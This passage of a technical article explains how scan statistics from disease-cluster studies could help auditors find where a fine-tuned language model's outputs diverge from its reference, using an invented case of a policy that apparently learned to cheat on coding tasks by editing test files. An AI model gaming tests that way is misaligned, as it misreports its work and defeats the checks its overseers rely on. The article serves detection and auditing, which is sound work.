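$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{LLR} = {} & c\ln\frac{c}{n} + (n-c)\ln\frac{n-c}{n} + (C-c)\ln\frac{C-c}{N-n} \\ & + (N-n-C+c)\ln\frac{N-n-C+c}{N-n} - C\ln\frac{C}{N} - (N-C)\ln\frac{N-C}{N}.\end{aligned}$$

With 100 responses in each group, the example scores 10.1, close to the Poisson result because flags are rare. With only 20 in each group, 18 of the 20 responses in one group have flags, against 42 of the 180 elsewhere, and the score is 17.9. The Poisson model understates how unusual this is because it allows 25 flags in a group of 20 responses. The company should therefore use the Bernoulli version unless flags are rare.

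Either way, the result depends on the number of cases expected under the null hypothesis. Among women under 50, Kulldorff and colleagues found the strongest cluster in the District of Columbia, with 144 deaths where 87 were expected based on the women's ages (p = 0.0002). When they also adjusted for race, the expected number rose to 106 and the p-value to 0.207 for the same 144 deaths. In the company's case, harmless fine-tuning might produce more flags on prompts about tests than on other prompts. An expectation of 6 would then be too low, and the scan would report a cluster that isn't evidence of cheating.

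### Testing the highest score

The usual test is a Monte Carlo simulation, which generates many data sets under the null hypothesis. Abrams, Kleinman and Kulldorff (2010), in *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics*, describe the usual null for a disease map: the total number of cases stays fixed, and each case falls independently in a region with a probability proportional to its population. For the company, the test would go like this:

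1. Assign each of the 60 flags at random to one of the ten groups, with a probability of one-tenth for each.
2. Score every group and keep only the highest score.
3. Repeat both steps many times, usually 999 or 9,999.
4. Rank the real highest score among the simulated ones.

If $R$ is the number of simulations and $b$ the number whose highest score is at least as high as the real one, then

$$p = \frac{b + 1}{R + 1}.$$

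Adding one to both the numerator and the denominator counts the real data as one more draw, so the p-value can never be zero. Its smallest possible value is 0.001 with 999 simulations and 0.0001 with 9,999.

This example is simple enough to calculate directly. Some group would get 18 or more of the 60 flags in about one random assignment in 6,900. In 999 simulations, there would probably be no such assignment, giving a p-value of 0.001, and 9,999 simulations would give about 0.0002. The concentration on prompts about tests is very unlikely to be chance if random assignment is the right null hypothesis.

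A weaker result shows why step 2 matters. Suppose the highest group had 12 flags, twice the expected number, for a score of 2.7. If the company had named that group before looking at the data, the p-value would be about 0.015, because a given group gets 12 or more flags by chance about 1.5% of the time. But the company looked at all ten groups and picked the highest. In about 14% of random assignments, at least one group gets 12 or more flags, so the scan's p-value is about 0.14.

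The single p-value covers the whole search because every simulated data set goes through the same search, with the same number of opportunities for a high score to arise by chance. At a 5% threshold, the probability of reporting a significant cluster when the null hypothesis is true is about 5%, whether the scan tries ten regions or ten thousand. The simulation also accounts for overlap between regions. If two circles share nearly all their counties, their scores rise and fall together in both the real and simulated data, so scanning the second circle adds little to the probability of a high score by chance.

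The p-value accounts only for the search that the simulation repeats. If the company tried three ways of sorting its prompts and reported the one with the strongest cluster, it would have to repeat all three in every simulation. Neill and Moore note that a scan with too few shapes for its candidate regions can miss clusters that fit none of them, while a scan with too many raises the score that chance can reach and makes each real cluster harder to detect. The simulation also assumes that cases are independent, which is probably not true of neighboring tokens.

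### More than one cluster

In the breast cancer study, the highest score belonged to a broad region around New York City and Philadelphia. The scan also found several separate regions with lower scores, known as secondary clusters. The table shows some of them, along with the two counties that the congressional rule would have picked in the later period:

| Area | Deaths | Expected | Rate compared with the rest of the Northeast | Score | p-value |
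|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City and Philadelphia | 24,044 | 23,040 | 7.4% higher | 35.7 | 0.0001 |
| Buffalo | 1,416 | 1,280 | 10.9% higher | 7.1 | 0.122 |
| Washington, DC | 712 | 618 | 15.4% higher | 6.9 | 0.147 |
| Boston | 5,966 | 5,726 | 4.7% higher | 5.5 | 0.398 |
| Eastern Maine | 267 | 229 | 16.6% higher | 3.0 | 0.994 |
| Hancock County, Maine | 67 | 53 | 26.3% higher | 1.7 | 1 |
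| Essex County, New York | 51 | 40 | 27.3% higher | 1.4 | 1 |

The two counties at the bottom had the highest rates and the lowest scores. An excess of 11 deaths over an expected 40 can easily occur by chance, while an excess of 1,004 over 23,040 cannot. The score therefore measures the strength of the evidence for a cluster, not the size of the increase in risk. *Spatially varying effects of measured confounding variables on disease risk* cites a study of sudden infant death in North Carolina in which the most likely cluster had a lower rate (3.8 deaths per 1,000 births) than a secondary cluster (4.1). An auditor looking for the most severe change in a model should check the rates as well as the ranking.

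Many of the high-scoring regions differ from the strongest cluster by only a few counties. Kulldorff and colleagues left most of these out because they add little information. They did look for smaller clusters inside the main one that were significant on their own, and found four. One was Long Island, which had prompted the original alarm. It had 2,935 deaths where they expected 2,620, an excess that was part of a much wider pattern.

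The usual p-value for a secondary cluster is conservative, meaning that it tends to be too high. This is because the test compares the second-highest score in the real data with the highest score in each simulated data set. A strong first cluster also makes the others look weaker by raising the average that the scan compares them with. Suppose that 13 of the company's 60 flags were in a second group, on prompts about speeding up slow code. With the first group's 18 flags included, the second group's score would be 3.5, with a p-value of about 0.056. If the company sets the first group aside, 42 flags remain in nine groups, or 4.7 per group. The second group's score rises to 6.0, and its p-value falls to about 0.004.

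SaTScan's bibliography lists a 2010 method by Zhang, Kulldorff and Assunção that adjusts for stronger clusters in this way. The adjustment could be important for fine-tuned models, where a harmless formatting change might produce the strongest cluster and hide a smaller one caused by cheating.

### The rest of the data or an outside expectation

Kulldorff's statistic compares a region with the rest of the data, so it can miss a change that happens everywhere. *An empirical comparison of spatial scan statistics for outbreak detection* (Neill, 2009) gives the example of an outbreak that doubles the count at every location. The ratio of the count inside a window to the count outside stays the same for every window, so the scan does not detect the outbreak.

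The alternative is an expectation-based scan, which takes $E$ from other data, such as counts from earlier weeks. It no longer scales the expected counts to match the observed total. The score uses only what happens inside the region:

$$\mathrm{LLR} = c \ln\frac{c}{E} + E - c \quad \text{if } c > E, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Suppose harmless fine-tunes of the company's model average 2 flags in each prompt group, and the new policy has 6 in every group. Kulldorff's statistic is zero for all ten groups, because none stands out from the others. The expectation-based score is 2.6 for each group and 25.9 for all ten together. If the policy had learned to cheat on every kind of task, only the expectation-based scan could detect it.

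Kawashima and colleagues showed that the two methods differ by one term in a regression model. Write $\mu_i$ for the average count that the model predicts at place $i$ and $\gamma_i$ for the baseline, which is the population or the expected count. Let $Z_i$ be 1 inside the region and 0 outside it. Then

$$\ln\frac{\mu_i}{\gamma_i} = \alpha + \theta Z_i.$$

The term $\theta$ is the extra risk inside the region, and $\alpha$ is the overall level. Kulldorff's statistic estimates $\alpha$ from the data, so a general rise increases that estimate and isn't counted as evidence of a cluster. The expectation-based scan fixes $\alpha$ at zero, so any general rise does count as evidence of a cluster.

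That makes the expectation-based scan more vulnerable to a bad baseline. If the company trained the new policy for longer than the harmless ones, the extra training alone might make flags more common in every group. Neill expected a similar weakness in disease surveillance, where misjudging the effect of the season or the day of the week makes every expected count wrong.

Neill compared 12 versions of the scan by adding artificial outbreaks to four real datasets of emergency visits and medication sales. The expectation-based Poisson scan did well across a wide range of conditions. Kulldorff's statistic was better at finding small outbreaks where daily counts were high, but it had very little power when an outbreak affected more than two-thirds of the locations. An auditor who doesn't know how widely a behavior has spread could run both, as long as the test accounts for the extra search.

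Neill also found that the Monte Carlo test did not improve detection in these experiments and could lead to many false alarms. One likely reason is that real counts vary more than the simulated ones, which follow a Poisson model. When there is enough history, Neill recommends comparing a day's highest score with the highest scores from real past days instead of simulated ones.

For fine-tuned models, the closest equivalent would be to run the same scan on many harmless fine-tunes and use their highest scores in place of simulated ones. By the same formula, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05 with 19 harmless models and 0.01 with 99. Training that many large models may be too expensive, although small ones would be affordable.

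### Brain cancer in Los Alamos

In the summer of 1991, residents of Los Alamos, New Mexico, drew up a list of people who they believed had recently died of brain cancer. Many had lived close together in a neighborhood called Western Area. The town is home to the nuclear laboratory that developed the first atomic bomb, and residents feared that radioactive emissions or waste had caused the deaths. The Department of Energy paid the state health department to investigate.

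Athas and Key (1993), in *Los Alamos Cancer Rate Study*, found that Los Alamos County's rate of brain and nervous system cancer from 1986 to 1990 was 81% above the rate in the state reference population. The county's rate was based on only ten cases, and the difference was not statistically significant. Western Area had the highest rate of the county's five census tracts, based on three cases in 11 years.

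This evidence is weak, as a rough calculation shows. At the state's rate, the county would have had about 5.5 cases, and a Poisson count with that average reaches ten or more about 5% of the time. The result would be borderline even if investigators had chosen Los Alamos in advance, but they chose it because residents had already noticed the cases. If each of New Mexico's 33 counties had a similar chance of such an excess, one or two would probably have one in any five-year period.

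Athas and Key later published a formal test with Kulldorff and others, *Evaluating cluster alarms* (1998). They used a space-time scan, which varies both the place and the period, so it can allow for an alarm having singled out both. The state data on SaTScan's *Brain Cancer Incidence in New Mexico* page run from 1973 to 1991 and include age, race and sex. After correcting for preselection and multiple testing, the researchers found that the excess in Los Alamos was not statistically significant.

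The first investigation did find a significant excess of thyroid cancer, which had not caused the alarm. There were 17 cases in 1986–1990, a rate nearly four times the state's. Athas and Key had reviewed 23 major cancers, so about one might have reached significance by chance, but they considered the excess large enough to recommend looking into its causes.

The result for brain cancer also does not prove that nothing in Los Alamos raised the risk. Athas and Key warned that with so few cases, a small or moderate increase was unlikely to reach significance even if it was real. A company with only ten flagged responses would have a similar problem, but it could sample thousands more responses from the same model and rerun the scan, while a county has to wait years for more data.

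## How can the tokens of a response be scanned?

A response is a sequence of tokens, so a scan can slide windows along it, as the earliest scans did along a line of dates. An auditor first has to choose a text for both models to score, a number to assign to each token, and a way to compare responses of different lengths, and each of these choices can hide a cluster or create one.

### Whose text both models score

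Either model can write the text to be scored. As *Sparse but Critical* describes it, scoring the policy's text shows how the reference would have to change to imitate the policy. Scoring the reference's text shows where the policy would have departed from it.

The choice of whose text to score matters most for the log ratio, because it determines the sign of the average. At each position, the average log ratio is the KL divergence on the policy's text, which can't be negative, and minus the KL divergence in the other direction on the reference's text, which can't be positive. At the code fence in the invented example, the average is 1.76 on the policy's text and −1.76 on the reference's. A scan for high sums would find the fence in the first case and miss it in the second, even though both cases compare the same two models. An auditor who scores the reference's text should therefore look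 for low sums, or use a divergence, which is never negative.

The policy's text can also create clusters. Once the policy has written something unusual, the reference must predict from an unfamiliar prefix and may become less certain, a possibility that *Sparse but Critical* raises for its SFT model. Divergence could then stay high for a while after a single real departure. A cluster that appears only on the policy's text may be such an aftereffect or a behavior that the reference never begins, and someone has to read the passage to tell which.

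### What number each token gets

The usual scores rank the two changes in the coding example differently:

| | New code fence | Name of the test file |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the reference | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Probability under the policy | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Log ratio if the policy writes it | 2.20 | 3.91 |
| KL divergence at that position | 1.76 | 0.15 |
| JS divergence at that position | 0.37 | 0.016 |
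| Flag for JS divergence above 0.1 | Yes | No |

The log ratio depends on the token that the policy writes. In the 5% of cases where the policy names the test file, the name scores higher than the fence. In the other 95%, the score at that position is −0.05, which is too small to notice. The two divergences average over every token the policy might have written, so they give the file name a low score in every response, and the flag never marks it. The log ratio is therefore the better score for a behavior that appears in few responses, as long as the auditor collects enough responses to catch it.

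Another weakness of flags is that they discard size. Twenty consecutive tokens at 0.09 produce no flags, while a single token at 0.11 produces one. But flags let the auditor use the Bernoulli formula for yes/no data.

Scores from different positions also need a common scale before anyone adds them up. A log ratio of 2 is remarkable where the reference was sure of the next token and ordinary where it was not. Methods for finding machine-written text offer one solution. *LA-CPD* (2026) measures how far a token's log probability lies from its expected value under a frozen reference model, in standard deviations. Sun and Cai (2026), in *Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection*, use the scoring model's own predictions as the standard. For the log ratio, the equivalent would be

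$$z_t = \frac{\ell_t(y_t) - \mu_t}{\sigma_t},$$

where $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of $\ell_t(v)$ when the reference draws the token $v$.

This works badly for rare tokens. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the policy favors one of them more than the reference does. The standardized score of that token is then $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, where $p$ is its probability under the reference. The formula doesn't include the policy's probability, so the test file, with $p = 0.001$, scores 31.6 whether the policy has raised its probability to 0.05 or only to 0.0011. A token could therefore form a cluster just by being rare. The scores are also far from normally distributed, since a score of 31.6 would occur about once in every thousand draws from the reference itself but practically never under a normal distribution.

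Harmless fine-tunes probably provide a better standard. The auditor would measure their divergence at comparable positions, then subtract the average from the audited model's divergence and divide by the standard deviation. Some positions will still be noisier than others. *Segmenting Human–LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in dividing documents into human and machine-written parts. It usually scores whole sentences, and short sentences give noisy scores. With equal weights, the guaranteed accuracy of the boundaries depends on the noisiest score in the document. The paper proves that weighting each score by the inverse of its variance removes this dependence.

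### Lining up responses of different lengths

An auditor can scan one response without aligning it with others, but to find out whether many responses diverge at the same place, the auditor has to define "the same place."

Counting tokens from the start aligns the openings of the responses, but shorter responses end sooner, and by token 1,900 only the longest remain. If the model's long responses are mainly to problems where its predictions are uncertain, divergence could appear to rise late in the response only because the responses to easy problems have ended.

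*Sparse but Critical* instead measures position as a share of the response's length, dividing a token's index by the number of tokens. Sun and Cai use $(t-2)/(T-2)$ for token $t$ of $T$, which runs from 0 at the first token they predict to 1 at the last. This aligns the ends of responses, but events at a fixed distance from the start land at different positions. A decision at token 20 comes 10% of the way through a 200-token response and 1% of the way through a 2,000-token one. Training that lengthens responses would also shift the decision toward 0 on this scale, even if it stayed at token 20.

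The third option is distance from a template marker, such as the special token that ends a model's reasoning. In the coding example, the file name might always come a few tokens before the code fence, so counting back from the fence would align the file names. However, responses without a fence would be left out of the comparison. The relabeled fence would also produce a sharp cluster at distance zero, which is a formatting artifact.

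Averaging divergence across responses by token position can hide strong peaks that don't line up. Suppose each of 100 responses has one token with a JS divergence of 0.5 and almost none elsewhere. The average reaches 0.5 if the peaks all fall at the same position, but never rises much above 0.005 if they all fall at different positions. The smooth curves in *Sparse but Critical* hide isolated peaks in this way. It is therefore safer to scan each response separately and then check whether the high-scoring passages have anything in common.

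### The interval scan

Let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be the standardized scores of a response. The interval from token $j$ to token $k$ gets the score

$$T_{j,k} = \frac{z_j + z_{j+1} + \dots + z_k}{\sqrt{k-j+1}},$$

and the scan statistic is the highest such score over all intervals. The sum of $m$ independent scores with a standard deviation of 1 has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{m}$, so dividing by the square root of the length puts short and long intervals on the same scale. Walther (2022), in *Calibrating the scan statistic with size-dependent critical values*, derives the formula from a likelihood ratio. Half the square of $T_{j,k}$ is the logarithm of that ratio, which makes it the counterpart of Kulldorff's score for normal data.

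In an invented example, the twelve tokens of a response have scores of 0.1, −0.4, 0.3, 2.1, 1.8, 2.4, −0.2, 0.5, −0.9, 0.2, −0.3 and 3.0. Positions 4 to 6 add up to 6.3, and dividing by the square root of the interval's length gives 6.3/√3, or about 3.64. The final token alone scores 3.0. The interval from position 4 to position 12 covers both but scores only 2.87 because of the low values in between. The scan statistic is the highest score of any interval, which here is about 3.64.

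Twelve tokens contain 78 intervals. A Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, and 0.05/78 is about 0.00064. A standard normal score exceeds 3.2 with roughly that probability, so the run at positions 4 to 6 exceeds the threshold and the final token does not. This threshold assumes that the scores are independent and normal under the null hypothesis. If they are, it is a little too strict, because the intervals overlap. Real token scores are probably correlated and long-tailed, which could make it much too lenient.

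The result also depends on which intervals the auditor tests. If they test only single tokens, there are 12 tests and the threshold is about 2.6. The final token exceeds it, but no token in the run does. With only windows of three tokens, there are 10 tests and the threshold is similar. The run passes easily, but the final token fails because its score drops to 1.67 when averaged with the two tokens before it.

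### Why short and long intervals need different thresholds

Searching every interval length avoids having to guess the right one, but a single threshold then favors short intervals. The highest of $n$ independent normal scores is usually near $\sqrt{2\log n}$, or 3.7 for 1,000 tokens. The same tokens contain only ten separate intervals of 100, for which the value is about 2.1. The highest scores that arise by chance therefore come mostly from very short intervals, so a long, mild rise in divergence has to exceed a threshold set mainly by short ones.

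The standard adjustment, introduced by the statisticians Dümbgen and Spokoiny, overcorrects when it subtracts what chance typically produces at each length. Walther and Perry (2020) found in *Calibrating the scan statistic* that with 1,000 scores, one threshold for all lengths would be 4.14, but the adjustment raises the threshold for a single token to 5.09. That is almost as high as the 5.21 needed for 100,000 scores when all lengths share one threshold. The higher threshold is a serious drawback because RLVR makes many of its changes at isolated tokens.

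A smaller adjustment works better. For an interval of $w$ tokens, the Sharpnack–Arias-Castro threshold is

$$q_w = \sqrt{2\log\left[\frac{en}{w}(1+\log w)^2\right]} + \kappa,$$

where simulation determines $\kappa$. The Bonferroni scan needs no simulation when the null distribution of the scores is known. It lets long intervals begin and end only at widely spaced positions, because shifting a long interval by one token hardly changes its score. This leaves few enough intervals for a Bonferroni correction, with a separate share of the error rate for each range of lengths.

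Walther and Perry simulated sequences of 10,000 normal scores. Their results imply that each method needs the following average rise per token, in standard deviations, to detect a cluster 80% of the time with a 10% chance of a false alarm:

| Method | 1 token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 5.37 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Dümbgen–Spokoiny | 6.06 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Sharpnack–Arias-Castro | 5.37 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
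| Bonferroni scan | 5.72 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

The Sharpnack–Arias-Castro method detects long clusters better than a single threshold does, and it detects single tokens almost as well. But the gains are modest, and an auditor who expects isolated changes would lose little by using a single threshold.

Skewed data are a bigger problem. When Walther and Perry used Poisson counts with an average of 1, one position needed a rise of about 7.8 under the single threshold instead of 5.4, because chance produces high counts more often. Token divergences are probably even more skewed, since most are near zero and a few are large. One solution is to replace the scores with their ranks. Another is to shuffle the real scores many times and scan each shuffled version. But shuffling assumes every order is equally likely under the null hypothesis. Ordinary RLVR raises divergence near the start of a response,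 so a shuffled test could report a normal opening as a cluster.

### Finding watermarked passages with WISER

*Fast segmentation of watermarked texts from large language models* (Bonnerjee, Roy and Karmakar, 2025) introduces WISER, the closest working example of an interval search on language-model text. WISER finds watermarked passages in longer documents. Someone with the secret key to a watermark can compute a score for every token. WISER assumes that the scores of unmarked tokens are independent and follow one known distribution, regardless of the text. In marked passages, the average score can vary from token to token but must be higher by at least some fixed amount. The passages and the gaps between them must also be fairly long.

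For a document of 2,500 tokens, the method works like this:

1. Divide the text into 50 blocks of 50 tokens and add up the scores in each.
2. Keep the blocks whose sums exceed a threshold. In a document with no watermark, the highest of the 50 sums would exceed it only 5% of the time.
3. Join neighboring blocks that survive, and discard groups that are too short.
4. Extend each remaining group slightly at both ends, in case the first steps cut off part of a passage.
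5. Within each extended region, subtract the normal average and a small buffer from every score, and choose the interval with the highest total.

The buffer in the last step controls how readily the method merges clusters. In the twelve-score example, with a normal average of zero, the method selects positions 4 to 6 with a buffer of 0.5 and positions 3 to 12 with a buffer of 0.2. The smaller buffer joins the run to the final token across the five unremarkable tokens between them. Bonnerjee and colleagues set the buffer as a fraction of the average excess in the regions that survive screening.

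WISER was tested on 2,500-token texts with five watermarked passages, using six language models and a common type of watermark. Accuracy was the number of tokens in both the true and the estimated passages, divided by the number in either. WISER scored between 0.94 and 0.97, while three earlier methods scored between 0.38 and 0.87. Its running time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text. Checking every interval takes time proportional to the square of the length, and a 1,000-token response contains about 500,000 intervals.

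Accuracy was lower when the signal was weaker. In 500-token texts, WISER scored about 0.93 with two of the models. Its scores fell to 0.65 and 0.83 after random edits to 10% of the tokens, and to 0.35 and 0.49 after edits to 25%.

The researchers also tried reversing the order, first picking the 20 highest-scoring intervals and then applying a correction meant to limit false findings. Only about a quarter of the reported intervals contained any watermarked text. The correction did not account for the intervals having been chosen for their high scores, which is a form of the preselection bias in the cancer investigations.

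An auditor measuring policy divergence could use the same fast screening, the threshold based on the highest block and the rule against searching first and testing afterward. The known null distribution doesn't apply, because the divergence of a harmless fine-tune depends on the token, the position and how uncertain the reference was. The auditor would have to set the threshold using harmless fine-tunes instead.

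WISER's discarding step also fits poorly here. It removes isolated blocks because a watermark covers long passages, but the choice to edit a test file may show up in one token. If the two models then assign similar probabilities to the tokens that carry out the edit, the rest of the passage won't have the raised average that WISER requires. An auditor would have to keep isolated blocks and accept more false alarms.

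Change-point methods look for boundaries instead of whole intervals. In an example from *Adaptive Testing for Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models* (2025), a 500-token text switched between watermarked and unwatermarked passages at tokens 100, 200, 300 and 400, and the method found changes near all four. That method requires a watermark. The method by Li and colleagues uses a model's own probabilities instead, which makes it closer to the auditing problem. But it assumes that each segment has one of two authors, whereas in auditing one policy writes the whole response and departs from its reference by varying amounts.

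### Searching for recurring tokens instead of positions

An auditor can avoid the alignment problem by looking for tokens that recur anywhere in the responses. *What's the Difference?* (Hedderich, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Spotlight, which collects many responses from two models, or from one model with two prompts. It looks for token patterns, which are sets of tokens that occur together in a response in any order, and reports those that are systematically more common with one model or prompt. A person then reads the responses that contain those patterns.

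The researchers tested several pattern-finding methods on texts in which they had planted differences. They chose Premise, an algorithm that uses data compression to find non-redundant patterns that distinguish two groups of text. In one test, half the doctors in the first group of stories were men. Premise detected the difference when men made up 70% or more of the doctors in the second group, but not when they made up 60%. At 80%, ten stories per group were too few to detect the difference, but 50 were enough.

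Longer patterns were harder to find. In one test, Premise had to identify phrases that distinguished formal emails from informal ones. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of reported patterns that are correct) and recall (the share of true patterns found), was 0.37 out of 1. All the other methods that could handle the texts scored zero. Premise's score was low largely because of incomplete matches, such as finding "hope", "email", "finds" and "well" but missing "I" and "you". With credit for partial matches, its precision was 0.9 and its recall was 0.7. It also tended to miss rare patterns, which is a serious weakness for an auditor looking for occasional cheating.

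On real models, Spotlight found changes that nobody had planted. After an upgrade from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, stories about a "Doctor Li" contained "she" more often, and the share of female doctors rose from 56% to 79%. Another comparison changed only the separator in a set of opinion questions, from a line break to a double bar. The model copied the bar into 23% of its answers and disagreed with 92% of the opinions instead of about half. Spotlight listed the formatting artifact and the change of substance together, with no way of ranking one above the other.

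Simply reading a sample of responses is an unreliable check on a scan. In a study with 50 participants, fewer than 60% of those who weren't shown a pattern noticed that the doctor's gender differed between two groups of short texts. Only 25% noticed that stories about farms in Kansas and Kenya mentioned different crops. More people found the differences when they saw the relevant pattern. In the farming task, 54% reported other differences, although only the crops differed systematically.

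Pattern mining could find edited tests anywhere in a response, which a scan by position might miss. But it uses only the text the models write, so it can't detect a higher probability of cheating until cheating appears in the sample. It also ignores word order, so a pattern of words about editing a test file could match a response that only warns against doing so.

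## How can prompt types and templates be scanned?

Prompts have no natural neighbors, unlike counties, which share borders, or tokens, which follow one another. A request to repair a failing Python test resembles other requests about tests, in Python or in the same template. A scan over prompts therefore groups them by attributes such as topic, language and template, and each candidate region is a combination of attribute values.

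### Regions without a map

Suppose the company labels each coding prompt with one of ten topics, one of five programming languages and one of four templates, and notes whether the model can see the tests. To form a region, the company picks one or more values of each attribute. One region might contain prompts about repairing tests or speeding up code, in Python, from any template, with the tests visible. There are 1,023 ways to pick from the topics, 31 from the languages, 15 from the templates and 3 from the two test conditions, which makes about 1.4 million regions.

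Attributes can also come from the words in the prompts. *Divisi* (2025) describes an interactive tool for exploring subgroups of data and tries it on prompts that can lead a language model to unsafe responses. Each attribute recorded whether a prompt contained any word from one of 5,000 clusters of related words. One subgroup combined words about enforcement with words about law. It contained prompts about evading the authorities, and both responses were unsafe for 84% of them. Divisi doesn't run a scan statistic, but a scan could use the same attributes.

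How an auditor groups the prompts affects what a scan can find. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues, 2026) scans a model's decisions, such as loan approvals, for combinations of places whose regular visitors get different outcomes. The places don't have to be adjacent, and the method needs only the model's outputs, not the correct decisions. Because the results change with the map grid, the paper repeats the analysis with several grids. Grouping prompts by topic has the same problem, since a broad topic can dilute a cluster and a narrow one may contain too few responses to show it.

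### Twenty candidates instead of a million

Even one attribute with 20 values has 1,048,575 non-empty sets of values. Neill (2012), in *Fast subset scan for spatial pattern detection*, proved that for many common scores, including Kulldorff's and the expectation-based Poisson score, the best set is always among just 20 candidates. The method, linear-time subset scanning, has three steps:

1. Divide the observed count for each value by its expected count.
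2. Rank the values from the highest ratio to the lowest.
3. Score the top value alone, then the top two, then the top three and so on, and keep the best set.

Each of the company's ten prompt groups had 6 expected flags, but the group about failing tests had 18 and the group about slow code had 13. If the other eight had 5, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3 and 3, Kulldorff's score would be 9.2 for the first group alone, 14.8 for the top two and 11.5 for the top three. The scan would report the top two together, because none of the other 1,022 possible sets can score higher. If the expected counts differed, the groups would be ranked by the ratio of observed to expected flags. A group with 8 flags where harmless models average 2 would rank above a group with 18 where they average 6.

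The proof shows that skipping a higher-ranked value never helps. Suppose the best set has $C$ observed and $B$ expected flags. It includes a value with $x_1$ observed and $y_1$ expected, but leaves out one with a higher ratio, $x_2/y_2$. There are two ways to repair this: drop the first value or add the second. Average the counts of the two repaired sets, with weights $y_2/(y_1+y_2)$ and $y_1/(y_1+y_2)$. The average expected count is exactly $B$, and the average observed count is

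$$C + \frac{x_2 y_1 - x_1 y_2}{y_1 + y_2}.$$

The fraction is positive because the second ratio is higher. The score rises with the observed count, so the average point scores at least as high as the original set. The score is also convex in the two counts, so a point between two sets can't score higher than both. Therefore, at least one repair doesn't lower the score, and repeated repairs produce a set of the top-ranked values.

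The fast search has a statistical drawback, because considering all possible sets raises the score that can arise by chance. The highest-scoring set may also combine unrelated values. For disease maps, Neill ran the subset scan separately within each neighborhood, which detected emerging outbreaks two days earlier than existing methods. A prompt scan could similarly restrict each search to related topics.

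### Several attributes at once

The ranking works for one attribute at a time, so a search over several attributes alternates between them. Neill and Kumar (2013), in *Fast Multidimensional Subset Scan for Outbreak Detection and Characterization*, describe a scan of this kind that identifies which part of a population an outbreak affects. For prompts, the search would go like this:

1. Start with a random set of values for each attribute.
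2. Keep the sets for all attributes but one. Using only prompts that match them, rank the values of the remaining attribute and choose its best set.
3. Do the same for each of the other attributes, and keep cycling until the score stops rising.
4. Restart from other random sets, and report the highest score from any start.

No step can lower the score, but the search may stop at a local maximum, where changing any single attribute makes things worse and changing two together would help. In this invented example, the expected count is 10 flags in each cell:

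| | Template 1 | Template 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing tests | 30 flags | 10 flags |
| Speeding up code | 10 flags | 40 flags |

A search that starts with the first topic picks template 1 and stops with an expectation-based score of 13.0. Starting with the second topic leads to template 2 and a score of 25.5, the best possible. If the search starts with both topics, it keeps both templates and stops at 23.0. It then reports all the prompts, which have 40 expected flags in total, as a single cluster, although half of them are ordinary.

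Restarts reduce this risk but don't eliminate it. McFowland, Speakman and Neill (2013), in *Fast Generalized Subset Scan for Anomalous Pattern Detection*, used a similar alternation and found that 50 random restarts located a nearly optimal set with high probability, with each start needing fewer than three rounds on average. If there are few attributes and values, an auditor could avoid the problem by checking every region.

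### A score without a fixed threshold

So far, the company has flagged responses whose divergence exceeds one threshold. A high threshold misses many small changes, and a low one buries a few large changes among ordinary responses. The nonparametric scan tries many thresholds and makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It first turns each response's divergence into an empirical p-value by ranking it against responses from harmless fine-tunes to the same kind of prompt:

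$$p_i = \frac{1 + \text{number of harmless responses with at least as much divergence}}{1 + \text{number of harmless responses}}.$$

If the new policy behaves like the harmless ones, about 5% of its p-values should fall below 0.05 and about 1% below 0.01. Many responses could have the same score, and counting every tie as "at least as much" would make the data look more ordinary than they are, so McFowland and colleagues give tied values a range of p-values.

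For a region with $N$ p-values, let $N_\alpha$ be the number at or below a threshold $\alpha$. If their share is higher than $\alpha$, the Berk–Jones score is

$$F_\alpha = N\left[\frac{N_\alpha}{N}\ln\frac{N_\alpha/N}{\alpha} + \left(1-\frac{N_\alpha}{N}\right)\ln\frac{1-N_\alpha/N}{1-\alpha}\right],$$

and otherwise it is zero. The expression in brackets is the KL divergence between the observed share of low p-values and the expected one. Suppose a region has 200 responses, and 24 have p-values below 0.05 where chance predicts 10. The share is 0.12, and the score is about 7.5. The region's final score is the highest over all the thresholds. If 11 of those 24 were also below 0.01, where chance predicts 2, the score at that threshold would be about 10.0, and the region would get 10.0.

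The formula treats the p-values as independent, but those for near-duplicate prompts probably aren't. It also doesn't account for searching for the highest score. Among 200 responses from a harmless model, about ten will have p-values below 0.05. A search that could pick individual responses would pick those ten, and their score would be 10 ln 20, or about 30, four times the score of the region with a real excess. Building regions from attribute values prevents this, unless the attributes are fine enough to single out individual responses.

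*Calibrated Nonparametric Scan Statistics for Anomalous Pattern Detection in Graphs* (Wang, Neill and Chen, 2022) measured the effect in searches for connected groups of nodes in a network. On four networks with purely random p-values, the best regions scored between 132 and 2,677. A simulation-based p-value, as in the earlier scans, accounts for scores that high, but the region itself can still be wrong. The uncalibrated scan tended to select loose thresholds and include nodes that were significant only by chance. Wang and colleagues therefore replace the expected share $\alpha$ with the highest share that chance produces in any region of the same size, estimated from 200 random data sets. Without this adjustment, an auditor might find a real cluster but include many harmless prompts in it.

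### Groups that a baseline misjudges

A bias scan looks for groups of people for whom a classifier's predicted probabilities are too high or too low. Zhang and Neill (2017), in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, introduced it for tools such as COMPAS, which predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Let $y_i$ be 1 if person $i$ reoffends and 0 if not, and let $r_i$ be the predicted probability. The null hypothesis is that all the predictions are right. The alternative is that, inside a region $S$, the true odds are $q$ times the predicted odds. For predictions that are too low, the score is

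$$F(S) = \max_{q>1}\Big[\ln q\sum_{i\in S} y_i - \sum_{i\in S}\ln(1 - r_i + q r_i)\Big].$$

For the company, $y_i$ would record whether a response is flagged, and $r_i$ would be the probability of a flag predicted by a model fitted to harmless fine-tunes. Each prompt then has its own predicted probability, which can depend on the topic, the reference model's entropy or the length of the response. If every $r_i$ is the same, the formula reduces to the Berk–Jones score, and 24 flags in 200 responses with a predicted rate of 5% again score 7.5.

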